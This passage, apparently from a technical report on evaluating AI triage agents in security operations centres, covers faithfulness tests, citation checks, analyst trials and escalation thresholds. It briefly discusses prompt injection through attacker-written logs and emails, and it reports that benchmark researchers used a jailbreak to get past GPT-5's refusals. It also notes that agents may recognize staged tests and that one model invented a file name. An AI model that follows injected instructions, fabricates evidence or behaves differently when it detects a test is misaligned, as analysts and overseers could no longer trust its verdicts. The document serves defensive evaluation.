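*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why the second term, the baseline, is necessary. Models have standing preferences, such as for options near the start of a list, and without a baseline those preferences look like an effect of the evidence. For example, an agent that closes most alerts will usually close the one being tested, so that decision alone doesn't show that the evidence influenced it.

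*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on thousands of unexpected behaviors. In one, the model Gemma 3 misread a short random-number program in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

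The table below shows made-up results for the 02:14 alert, with 30 runs of each version. The second column is for an agent that relied on the travel record, and the third is for one that closes nearly every alert from the finance department.

| Evidence given to the agent | "Close" verdicts if the record decided | "Close" verdicts if the department decided |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 27 | 27 |
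| No travel record | 6 | 26 |
| Current record showing the employee at home | 2 | 24 |
| No travel record, different department | 6 | 7 |

Removing the record lowers the first agent's closure rate by 70 percentage points. The second agent's rate drops by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the test finds no clear effect. Changing the department then shows that the department affected the second agent's closures.

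The rerun has to start before the agent looks up the travel record. In the original trace, the agent reached an interim verdict of "harmless" right after looking up the record. If the rerun keeps that verdict, the record can still influence the result.

The verdict may also depend on what replaces the record. An empty search result suggests that the employee is at home, while an error message leaves the question open. Without the record, the agent may also find the same trip in the employee's calendar and close the alert. Travel was then still the reason, even though the travel record wasn't necessary. An engineer has to read the agent's new searches before concluding that the rationale was unfaithful.

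The agent's second sentence, "No suspicious remote access found", needs a separate test. The engineer could replace the empty search result with a notice that the source has sent nothing since 01:50. If closures then fall from 27 to 5, the empty result influenced the verdict, although the agent cited only the travel record. The drop would also show that such a notice could have prevented the mistake.

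Sometimes the cause is in the agent's standing instructions rather than the evidence. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that needed to use a tool but had no file, so it invented a file name. Its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. If a SOC demands a one-word verdict, its agent may likewise be unable to report a missing log source.

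Removal tests can show that a stated reason had little effect, but they can't show that a rationale is complete, because nobody can test every possible influence. As with any rerun, the results apply only to the current version of the model, and they don't show whether the verdict was right.

Producing the table took 120 runs, or about $13 at AIDA's cost of about 11 cents per alert. That is little to spend on investigating one serious mistake, but testing all 10,000 daily alerts this way would cost about $132,000 a day. A SOC should therefore reserve removal tests for audits, purchasing decisions and incidents.

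### Three checks on a citation

Some claims in a rationale are easy to check against the logs. A sample summary from Eilertsen and colleagues' system includes the phrase "a high volume of failed login attempts from a single IP address". Software can count the attempts and the addresses. The summary also includes "potential credential abuse", an interpretation that a person has to judge.

The first check is whether the cited record exists and contains the value that the agent attributes to it. Yun and colleagues do this mechanically for an agent that transfers money. Their procedure finds every earlier record that contains the destination account number and checks whether the agent's citation leads to one of them. A SOC could do the same for internet addresses, file names and accounts. A match isn't proof, since the record may show that the firewall blocked the address.

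The second check is whether the record supports the claim. In the invented case, the citation would pass the first check but fail this one, because the agent wrote that the employee "is traveling" when the travel record showed only what someone had entered three weeks earlier.

Most available measurements of citation accuracy come from research agents that write reports from web pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the product. On a harder 2026 benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. If errors are independent, a rationale with five citations has a 73% chance of getting them all right at the 94% rate, and a 29% chance at the 78% rate.

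Comparable figures for security work are scarce. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, which tests 11 models on 25 incidents and 135 alerts. It compares their answers with known ones, so a right answer reached for a bad reason would presumably still count. A SOC can measure citation quality itself by having an analyst check 100 citations from past rationales. It should also count uncited claims, such as the agent's sentence about remote access. A small model could do routine checks. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small checking models match large ones at judging whether a source supports a claim, and cost far less.

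The third check, whether the agent left out contrary records, is the hardest. In its rationale for the 02:14 alert, the agent left out the 4.2 GB download and the classifier's score of 0.90. Software can help by listing the records the agent retrieved but didn't cite, though it can't list evidence the agent never searched for.

A second model can also look for gaps. The instructions for AIDA's Adversary, published by Tsegai and colleagues, require it to check whether the cited facts appear in the evidence. For a closed alert, it must also check whether there is a positive reason to think the activity was harmless or only a lack of evidence against it. That second check suits the 02:14 alert well, but the Adversary caught no missed attacks in testing, so a SOC shouldn't rely on such a reviewer alone. *DeepFaith* (2026) goes further and suggests that language models are better suited to communicating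 findings than to reasoning on their own.

### Evidence that an attacker wrote

Attackers write some of the text that an agent reads, such as phishing emails, the names of malicious files and parts of the requests that a web server logs. An agent that summarizes this material may repeat the attacker's account of events. If an attacker names a malicious file like a routine update, the agent may describe it as one in its rationale and cite a real log entry in support.

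The text may also contain instructions to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Thurner and colleagues left such attacks off the list of risks they gave practitioners, but the practitioners kept raising them. Models have become much better at resisting these attacks. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. About one attempt in 500 still succeeded, and an attacker can send 500 emails cheaply.

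An agent that resists an attacker's instructions can still be misled by false statements. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to sources that described their methods plausibly, but hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. This was true of all four models it compared, with or without reasoning text. An attacker who writes in the style of a careful technical report might therefore be more persuasive than one who gives orders.

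A rationale can pass a faithfulness test and correctly cite the evidence that decided the verdict, even if the attacker made up that evidence. The SOC needs to record who could have written each piece of evidence, and it shouldn't let an agent close an alert based only on text that the suspected intruder controls. An engineer can also remove that text and rerun the agent to see how much the verdict depends on it.

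In the invented case, the travel record may belong in this category. If employees enter their own trips, anyone who steals an account can enter one too. The record was three weeks old, which makes a forgery less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the attacker may have had the password for a month.

### How far measurements of the model's internals have come

Activations are attractive evidence because they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. Researchers have several tools for turning them into words. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features with short labels, a natural-language autoencoder writes a description of it, and an activation oracle is a model that answers questions about it.

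Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help explain ordinary behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's output and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behavior. Then they let it use one of the tools up to five times before it answered. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

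The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. Among the changes that altered the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases. In a SOC, such a tool's output might show that the agent was processing "travel" and "harmless activity". The analyst could have guessed that from the rationale, and the output wouldn't show that one led to the other.

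This was a narrow test. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviors that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that alter activations, because these come close to running the experiment itself. Triage would still be a harder setting, because two of the tools could read at most 32 positions in the text per use, or 160 in five uses, while AIDA processes about 34,000 tokens per alert.

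OpenAI mentions monitoring activations as one possible response to Astra's less informative reasoning text, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods that go beyond that text. For now, these methods are tools for researchers and model developers. An engineer who wants to know whether the travel record determined the verdict will learn more by removing the record and running the agent again.

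## Measuring whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

A removal test can show whether the travel record decided the verdict on the 02:14 alert, but not how the rationale affected the night-shift analyst. An experiment can test whether the rationale makes analysts more or less likely to catch the mistake by showing it to only some of them and scoring everyone's decisions against known answers.

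### Four rates instead of one average

Overall accuracy hides when an explanation helps and when it misleads, so an experiment should report four rates:

- how often analysts catch an attack that the system flagged
- how often they catch an attack that the system called harmless
- how often they close a harmless alert that the system called harmless
- how often they close a harmless alert that the system flagged as an attack

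The rate for attacks the system called harmless matters most, because in those cases the analyst is the last person who could stop the intruder. Many studies don't report this rate, and some measure trust instead.

### The Microsoft trial

The most informative experiment on security analysts so far comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's own agent, which classifies emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The participants were 167 outside analysts, who each judged 25 real emails and earned more for being fast and accurate. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

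- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, without AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first. They also got its verdicts, its rationales and a note on how often it was right.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but didn't know that an AI system had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes to see how analysts would respond to them. He reversed some verdicts and attached a rationale from another email to fit each new verdict. A phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, got the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one attack labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email labeled "malicious". The note gave the aware group the true share of correct verdicts in their queue, which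 was 80% for "malicious" verdicts and 95% for "not malicious" verdicts.

| Email and agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Aware group correct | Control group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, "malicious" | 4 | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, "not malicious" | 19 | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, "malicious" (wrong) | 1 | 46% | 52% |
| Attack, "not malicious" (wrong) | 1 | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict on an attack email missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. With one such email per analyst, that is about 26 of 56 people against 9 of 52, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, but the trial can't rule out a sizable one, because the margin of error runs from 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 more.

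Across the whole queue, the aware group got about 83% of emails right and the control group about 68%. Nearly all of the difference came from harmless emails. Both groups caught about four of the five attacks, because the aware group did slightly better on the attacks that the agent flagged but worse on the one that the agent missed, and these differences canceled out.

Whether such an agent reduces missed attacks therefore depends on how many it misses itself. If *e* is the share of attacks that the agent calls harmless, the aware group's results imply that analysts would miss

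0.46*e* + 0.12(1 − *e*)

of all attacks. The control group missed about 18%. The two are equal when *e* is about 17%, so analysts would do better with an agent that misses fewer attacks than that and worse with one that misses more. This break-even point is very rough, because the difference between 12% and 18% wasn't statistically significant.

Analysts had some reason to defer more to "not malicious" verdicts, which were more reliable according to the note. The order of the queue may also have contributed. The mislabeled attack always came after the five flagged emails, when analysts in the aware group expected almost all the remaining mail to be harmless. Results from the blind group could show how much the order mattered, but Bono compares only the aware and control groups on these emails.

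The trial also can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the verdict, because no group saw one without the other. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the rationale was in a text file among the email's other materials, and some analysts may never have opened that file. The results show that a wrong verdict with a plausible rationale did harm, but the verdict alone might have done just as much.

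Bono also measured productivity as attacks found per minute. Analysts with an error-free agent found 6.5 times as many as the control group. When the agent had 80% precision and recall and the queue contained more attacks, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the agent's sorting of the queue and 17% from its verdicts and explanations. The calculation assumes that nobody reviews the emails the agent calls harmless, so most of the 83% comes from skipping emails rather than reading them in a better order.

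The aware group spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. (Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but they add up to the session totals only if they are minutes.) Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply approve "malicious" verdicts. This is plausible, since they rejected nearly half of the wrong ones, though they were much less critical of "not malicious" verdicts.

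### Other experiments on security tasks

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
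| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Participants read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took more effort but led to better decisions, perhaps because participants could change an alert's details and see how the recommendation changed.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so even the best style might be no better than giving a recommendation alone. Rajhans also doesn't report separate results for right and wrong recommendations. The experiment tested each style on only 96 decisions, so the gap between the best and worst styles is about 16 decisions. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, advises caution because of the small sample.

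In *ContextBuddy* (2025), Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues tested an assistant that selects the measurements most relevant to an alert and shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend a verdict. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each of three conditions. With all the measurements on screen, they got 65.4% right. With only the assistant's selection, accuracy rose to 86.5% and the average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds. When they could switch between the selection and the full set, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. That condition always came last, so fatigue may partly explain the drop.

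The improvement was 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of those came from harmless alerts that the researchers chose because they were easy to mistake for attacks. Nobody got these right when they saw all the measurements, but seven of 13 people did when they saw only the selected ones. Participants saw explanations in every condition, so the result supports showing people less information but doesn't show whether adding explanations helps.

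Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), with 148 analysts, is the largest of these studies after Bono's. Analysts who used Dropzone AI's investigation software finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than those without it. Dropzone AI is also the vendor whose survey on ignored alerts appeared earlier. The published summary doesn't separate cases where the software was right from cases where it was wrong. If it was right in nearly every scenario, analysts could have achieved these gains by copying its answers.

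Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that a confidence figure should come with a recommendation that reflects the cost of each kind of mistake. If a missed attack costs *C*ₘ and a false alarm costs *C*ₓ, an analyst should escalate when the calibrated probability of an attack is at least

*t* = *C*ₓ / (*C*ₓ + *C*ₘ)

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. On a public dataset of network traffic, using this threshold instead of 50% cut one classifier's misses from 27,400 to 77 but raised its false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

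That test used simulated analysts who were assumed to always follow the threshold, so the drop in misses shows the effect of a lower threshold, not how people respond to a display. The researchers also added a safety rule to escalate any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but it could never change a decision because the 9% threshold already escalated all those alerts. They have designed an experiment with 40 people but haven't run it.

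### Trust ratings and accuracy

The *ContextBuddy* results show why trust ratings are a poor substitute for scored decisions. Participants were far more accurate with the assistant's selection of measurements than with all the measurements on screen, but they trusted the explanations slightly less (4.95 versus 5.23). A SOC that chose between the two displays by trust would have picked the less accurate one.

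Rajhans reports that a measure called "trust calibration" rose from 54.2 for the confidence display to 77.9 for the combined style. The measure comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. Calibrated trust must rise when the AI system is right and fall when it is wrong, and a higher average score doesn't show that. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 94% of participants viewed AI more positively after using the product, but this is weak evidence of how many attacks they would miss.

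### How well analysts explain their own verdicts

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether real analysts can justify their decisions. They are a more realistic baseline for judging an agent's rationale than an ideal analyst who can justify every decision. Twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own systems and explain each verdict in writing. They used their normal tools but no AI.

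The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%), but they gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60 (37%). In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered the alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some participants confirmed that they had decided because the activity felt normal.

Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. One of the weakest came from someone with more than ten years in IT. The best came from analysts who compared several log fields and looked up machines in the company's asset database. Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or that database.

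The researchers graded strictly, rejecting answers such as "this is suspicious" and any explanation for a wrong verdict. With five minutes per case, some analysts may also have known more than they wrote. Six cases from one SOC can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that many good triage decisions depend on recognition rather than stated reasons.

If anything, this makes a misleading rationale from an agent more dangerous, since an analyst who works by intuition may find it hard to say what is wrong with a fluent argument. It also suggests that software can help by showing analysts relevant records they would otherwise not find in time.

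### Explanations and over-reliance in other fields

Much more research has been done outside security, and on average it finds that explanations add little to the benefit of AI advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who had AI advice alone by only 0.09. A difference of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people with advice alone, where 50% would mean no effect.

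Even 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so the large differences between explanation styles in Rajhans's small experiment seem less likely to replicate.

Haag measures overall accuracy, so a small average effect could hide a benefit when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong. Several experiments have measured these two cases separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, but they overruled wrong advice no more often.

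The same researchers showed some participants one assessment based on the car's photos and another based on its specifications. Participants followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment. The same effect could occur in a SOC when an agent cites a travel record and a calendar entry that both come from one booking.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI mainly when its prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators decided which ideas to reject. Unlike Bono's trial, it compared a group given only recommendations with a group also given written explanations. The explanations made evaluators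 more likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, including wrong recommendations, so they discarded more good ideas. Closing a real attack as harmless is a similar mistake, which makes it more plausible that the rationales in Bono's trial contributed to the missed attacks.

One reason may be that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which the presence of explanations alone increased trust, because participants didn't evaluate the content of each one.

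### Why the results differ

Explanations seem most likely to improve analysts' decisions when they make the AI's answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easier than solving the task alone. The sample rationales in Bono's paper don't make verification easier. One describes an email's branding and unsubscribe options as consistent with a professional newsletter. An analyst can confirm this only by examining the email, which is the same work as judging it without AI. A phishing email that copies a newsletter well would also fit the description.

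*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested explanations that are easier to check, in which a chatbot linked each claim about a dataset to the analysis steps and results behind it. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these links than without any explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate. A SOC wants both changes, although the researchers measured ratings instead of decisions. For the 02:14 alert, a link to the dated travel record could also have made the agent's claim look doubtful.

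The measured effect of an explanation also depends on the system's error rate. If an explanation makes people accept every recommendation, they will score 95% with a system that is right 95% of the time and 60% with one that is right 60% of the time. The same explanation could therefore look excellent in one study and harmful in another. In the used-car experiment, following correct advice 4.7 percentage points more often adds about 3.5 points to overall accuracy when three-quarters of the advice is correct, but less than half a point when only a tenth is correct.

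The evidence on how expertise matters is also mixed. Novices in Rajhans's experiment were more inclined to over-trust written rationales, which fits what practitioners said in interviews about junior staff. But non-experts who used ContextBuddy improved a great deal when the software helped them focus and left the verdict to them. The task may explain some of this difference, because someone who doesn't know how to classify network traffic has more to gain from help than an analyst who already recognizes most phishing. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), non-experts working on phishing and intrusion detection also relied more on a language model when the task was complex, which is when they were least able to check its answers.

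Most experiments last an hour or two, so participants have little chance to learn when the system fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on human–AI teams has seemed too pessimistic because it neglects this learning. That may be right where people quickly find out whether they were correct. Analysts who wrongly close an alert usually don't find out quickly, so a SOC would have to provide the feedback itself.

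### A trial that a SOC could run

A SOC can test whether its agent's rationales help by comparing three conditions: the alert and logs alone, the alert and logs with the agent's verdict, and the alert and logs with both the verdict and the rationale. Comparing the last two isolates the rationale's effect, which Bono's trial couldn't do. All three conditions should present alerts in random order so that sorting doesn't affect the results.

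1. **Collect past alerts with known answers.** Two people should confirm each answer independently. Even in the carefully prepared study by Moosmann and colleagues, the main table lists one case as a false alarm while a footnote calls it a true one.
2. **Restore the logs.** Analysts must be able to check the agent's claims, so they need a copy of the SIEM's data from the time of each alert. The trial should never place a wrong verdict on a live alert.
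3. **Build blocks of 40 alerts.** A block could contain 24 harmless alerts and 8 attacks with right verdicts, plus 4 attacks that the agent calls harmless and 4 harmless alerts that it calls attacks. The agent is then right 80% of the time.
4. **Rotate the blocks.** Each analyst works in every condition but never sees the same alert twice. Across the team, every block should appear equally often in each condition, so that one condition doesn't get the easier alerts.
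5. **Tell analysts what to expect.** They should know that some verdicts are wrong and roughly how many, as Bono's participants did. Managers shouldn't see individual scores.
6. **Record more than the verdict.** The software should log the time taken and which records each analyst opened. A rationale that leads people to stop opening logs is a warning sign even if they happen to be right.

The best wrong verdicts to use are ones the agent has actually given, such as its verdict on the 02:14 alert, because their rationales are wrong in realistic ways. If there aren't enough, the team can ask a language model to argue for a wrong verdict using only true records. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which researchers trained a chatbot to give bad security advice with false justifications, such as the claim that modern practice no longer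 requires long passwords.

The main result is the share of attacks that analysts miss after a wrong "harmless" verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

decisions on such attacks. The table assumes that analysts miss 30% of them when they see the verdict alone.

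| Miss rate with rationale | Decisions needed per condition | Per analyst, in a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91 | 9 |
| 45% | 160 | 16 |
| 40% | 354 | 35 |
| 35% | 1,374 | 137 |

Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would require each of ten analysts to review 16 such attacks per condition, which takes four blocks. Three conditions make 12 blocks with 480 alerts, including 48 different attacks that the agent calls harmless. At two minutes per alert, that is 16 hours per analyst, which a SOC could spread over two months. The formula treats every decision as independent, but one analyst's decisions tend to be similar and some attacks are harder than others. The final analysis should account for both, and may need more cases.

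Many SOCs are too small for this trial, since Moosmann and colleagues put the typical team at two to ten people. These teams could pool their results or ask the vendor to run the trial and publish all four rates. They can also leave out the condition without AI, which saves a third of the time, but then the trial can't show whether analysts would do better without the agent.

A larger trial could also compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure while varying the reasoning, source citations and confidence figures they see, as Thurner and colleagues suggest. It could have analysts decide before they see the agent's verdict, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that combining judgments people and AI made independently was more accurate than giving people AI advice. A SOC could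 apply this by having a second analyst review the alerts on which the first analyst and the agent disagree.

Attacks make up 30% of the alerts in this design, far more than in real work, so participants will probably be more vigilant than they would be on a night shift. The miss rates are therefore more useful for comparing displays than for predicting how many attacks the SOC will miss.

The team should decide before the trial what result would make it remove the rationale from the screen. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough reason to keep it. Suppose analysts miss 30% of the attacks that the agent wrongly calls harmless, both with and without the rationale, and the trial records 160 such decisions in each condition. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points either way, so the rationale could be causing up to ten more missed attacks for every 100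 that the agent wrongly calls harmless.

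## Deciding which recommendations to act on, check or automate

A SOC can learn from a trial how its analysts handle the agent's recommendations, but with 10,000 alerts a day, the analysts will never look at most of those recommendations. A manager therefore has to decide which ones the agent may carry out alone and which a person must check first. That decision should depend on how serious each kind of error would be, whether staff can undo the action, how reliable the agent has been on that type of alert, and whether the evidence for the alert is complete.

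### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is an attack, *C*ₘ the cost of a missed attack and *C*ₓ the cost of a false alarm. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *C*ₘ, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*ₓ. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) *C*ₓ ≤ *p* *C*ₘ

which rearranges to the threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir want analysts to see:

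*p* ≥ *C*ₓ / (*C*ₓ + *C*ₘ)

In their example, a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%, but that ratio is probably far too low for most SOCs. If an investigation costs $50 and a breach costs $4.88 million, the threshold is about 0.001%, and even an average alert is more likely than that to be real.

No SOC can investigate every alert, so in practice the number of analysts sets the threshold. A SOC with time for 500 investigations a day takes the 500 most suspicious alerts, and its threshold is the probability that the 500th is an attack. If that probability is 0.2%, the SOC is acting as if a missed attack cost 499 times as much as a false alarm, or about $25,000. A manager who thinks a missed attack costs more than that has a good argument for hiring analysts or automating some of their work.

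### One score, four probabilities

The formula needs a probability, and a raw score usually isn't one. If a classifier was calibrated on half attacks and half harmless alerts, the SOC has to multiply the odds implied by the score (nine to one for 0.90) by the odds of an attack among the SOC's own alerts of that type. The share of alerts that are real threats varies by alert type. Bono found that 11.88% of live phishing reports at Microsoft were malicious. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related alerts in the first half of 2026 were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks.

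| Type of alert | Share that are real | Probability behind a score of 0.90 | Above 9.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts in one large SOC | 0.01% | 0.09% | No |
| A SOC with 100 attacks in 10,000 alerts | 1% | 8.3% | No |
| AI-related alerts | 5.8% | 36% | Yes |
| Emails that employees report | 11.88% | 55% | Yes |

An engineer would have to check the table's assumption that the evidence is equally strong for every type. A single threshold on the raw score would treat all four rows alike.

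Chowdhury and Tanvir correct scores with two standard methods. Both relate the score to the observed share of attacks, one with an S-shaped curve and the other with a step function that never decreases. Both need past alerts already known to be attacks or false alarms. A SOC with one attack a day collects about 365 attacks a year across all alert types. That is too few to fit a detailed curve for each type, so the SOC may have to use a few broad score bands instead.

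An agent's stated confidence should also be checked against the threshold for escalating. In the invented case, the agent recommended closing the 02:14 alert and gave its confidence as 0.85. If that figure were calibrated, the chance of an attack would be 15%, which is well above even the lenient 9.1% threshold and therefore a reason to escalate the alert.

### What 99.94% correct closures can hide

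Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks. Its system catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly escalates 10% of the harmless alerts.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,915 closures, 99.94% are right, but closing alerts at random would be right 99% of the time. The five wrong closures leave five attackers inside with nobody looking for them.

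An obvious safeguard is to have analysts review some closures at random. If a share *q* of closures are attacks, the chance that *n* reviews include at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 5/8,915, the SOC has to review about 5,340 closures for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. That takes 334 eight-hour shifts at half an hour per closure. The formula assumes a continuing stream of closures with the same miss rate. Sampling only from this batch would require about 4,000 reviews. If reviewers overlook 17% of the attacks they see, as Bono's control group did, the 5,340 reviews rise to about 6,430.

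A smaller sample is easy to misread. A team that reviews 300 closures and finds no attacks can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all closures are attacks. But 1% of 8,915 closures is 89, so the system could still be missing most of the 100 attacks.

If only one in 10,000 alerts is an attack, random review can't measure the miss rate. The same system would miss one attack every 20 days, and the SOC would need to review about 540,000 closures, which is everything it closed in two months.

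### Planting attacks

The other way to measure misses is to stage attacks. Testers carry out the steps of an attack on accounts and machines set aside for this, the usual tools raise alerts, and the team records what the agent does with them. If the agent's true miss rate were 5%, it would catch 59 attacks in a row only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Catching all 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. If the agent misses one attack, the team needs 93 tests in total to support the same limit. Supporting a limit of 1% takes 299 tests without a miss.

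This takes far less work than 5,340 reviews, but the result covers only attacks like the ones planted, and a team can plant only attacks it has thought of. Testing with 59 copies of one password attack shows little about how the agent would handle a malicious software update. The agent may also recognize a test, for example because the account is called "test-user".

Random review doesn't have this limitation. It is hopeless for estimating a rate, but it may turn up an attack of a kind nobody planned for, or a log source that has been silent for weeks, so a SOC needs both. The SOC can also improve its odds of finding missed attacks by reviewing the riskiest closures first. In ALERT-BENCH, closures after empty searches contained a disproportionate share of the missed attacks. If that held here, reviewing only those closures would cut the 5,340 to a little over 3,000.

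The team should repeat some of the planted tests on a copy of the SIEM with one collector stopped, because an agent that passes 59 tests with complete logs may still close the 02:14 alert when some are missing.

### What benchmarks say about current agents

The hypothetical system above resembles systems that have been tested. In SIABench, Jajodia and colleagues gave models a network alert with the recorded traffic that triggered it and asked whether the alert was real. The first set of alerts had 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, and the second had 5 attacks and 30 false alarms.

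| Model | First set correct | Second set correct | Attacks missed, both sets | False alarms escalated, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 97.1% | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96% | 88.57% | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 |

GPT-5 scored 97.1% on the second set, but it missed one of only five attacks. Based on both sets, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%. It raised no false alarms, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, or about 370 false escalations in 10,000 alerts.

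Models did much worse on full investigations. Jajodia and colleagues built 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which address scanned the network and which file the attacker ran. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 81.7% of an incident's questions correctly on average, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in only 5. An early mistake often led to wrong answers later, since a model that fails to extract a malicious file can't analyze it.

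The stronger models' failures are also harder to detect, so a SOC can't rely on a newer agent to indicate when a question is too hard for it. GPT-4o failed on 45.4% of the questions, and in more than half of those failures it gave up or ran out of turns, which software can detect. GPT-5 failed on 19.3%, but about three-quarters of its failures were wrong answers that looked like any other answer.

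Both models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. AIDA's low miss rate on ALERT-BENCH in 2026 also suggests this, though almost all of the attacks there were web scans. SIABench is a poor guide to whether an agent is ready to close alerts alone, for two reasons. It assumes that all the evidence is intact and accessible, so it doesn't test for the failure in the invented case. And GPT-5 at first returned policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules) to get it to complete the tasks, which a SOC could hardly rely on in daily operations.

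The results by question type are more useful for deciding what an agent may do on its own. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered every question about reconnaissance, but only 71% of those about how the attacker first got in. A team might let such an agent close alerts about blocked scans long before letting it close alerts about strange sign-ins.

### Closing alerts that nobody reads

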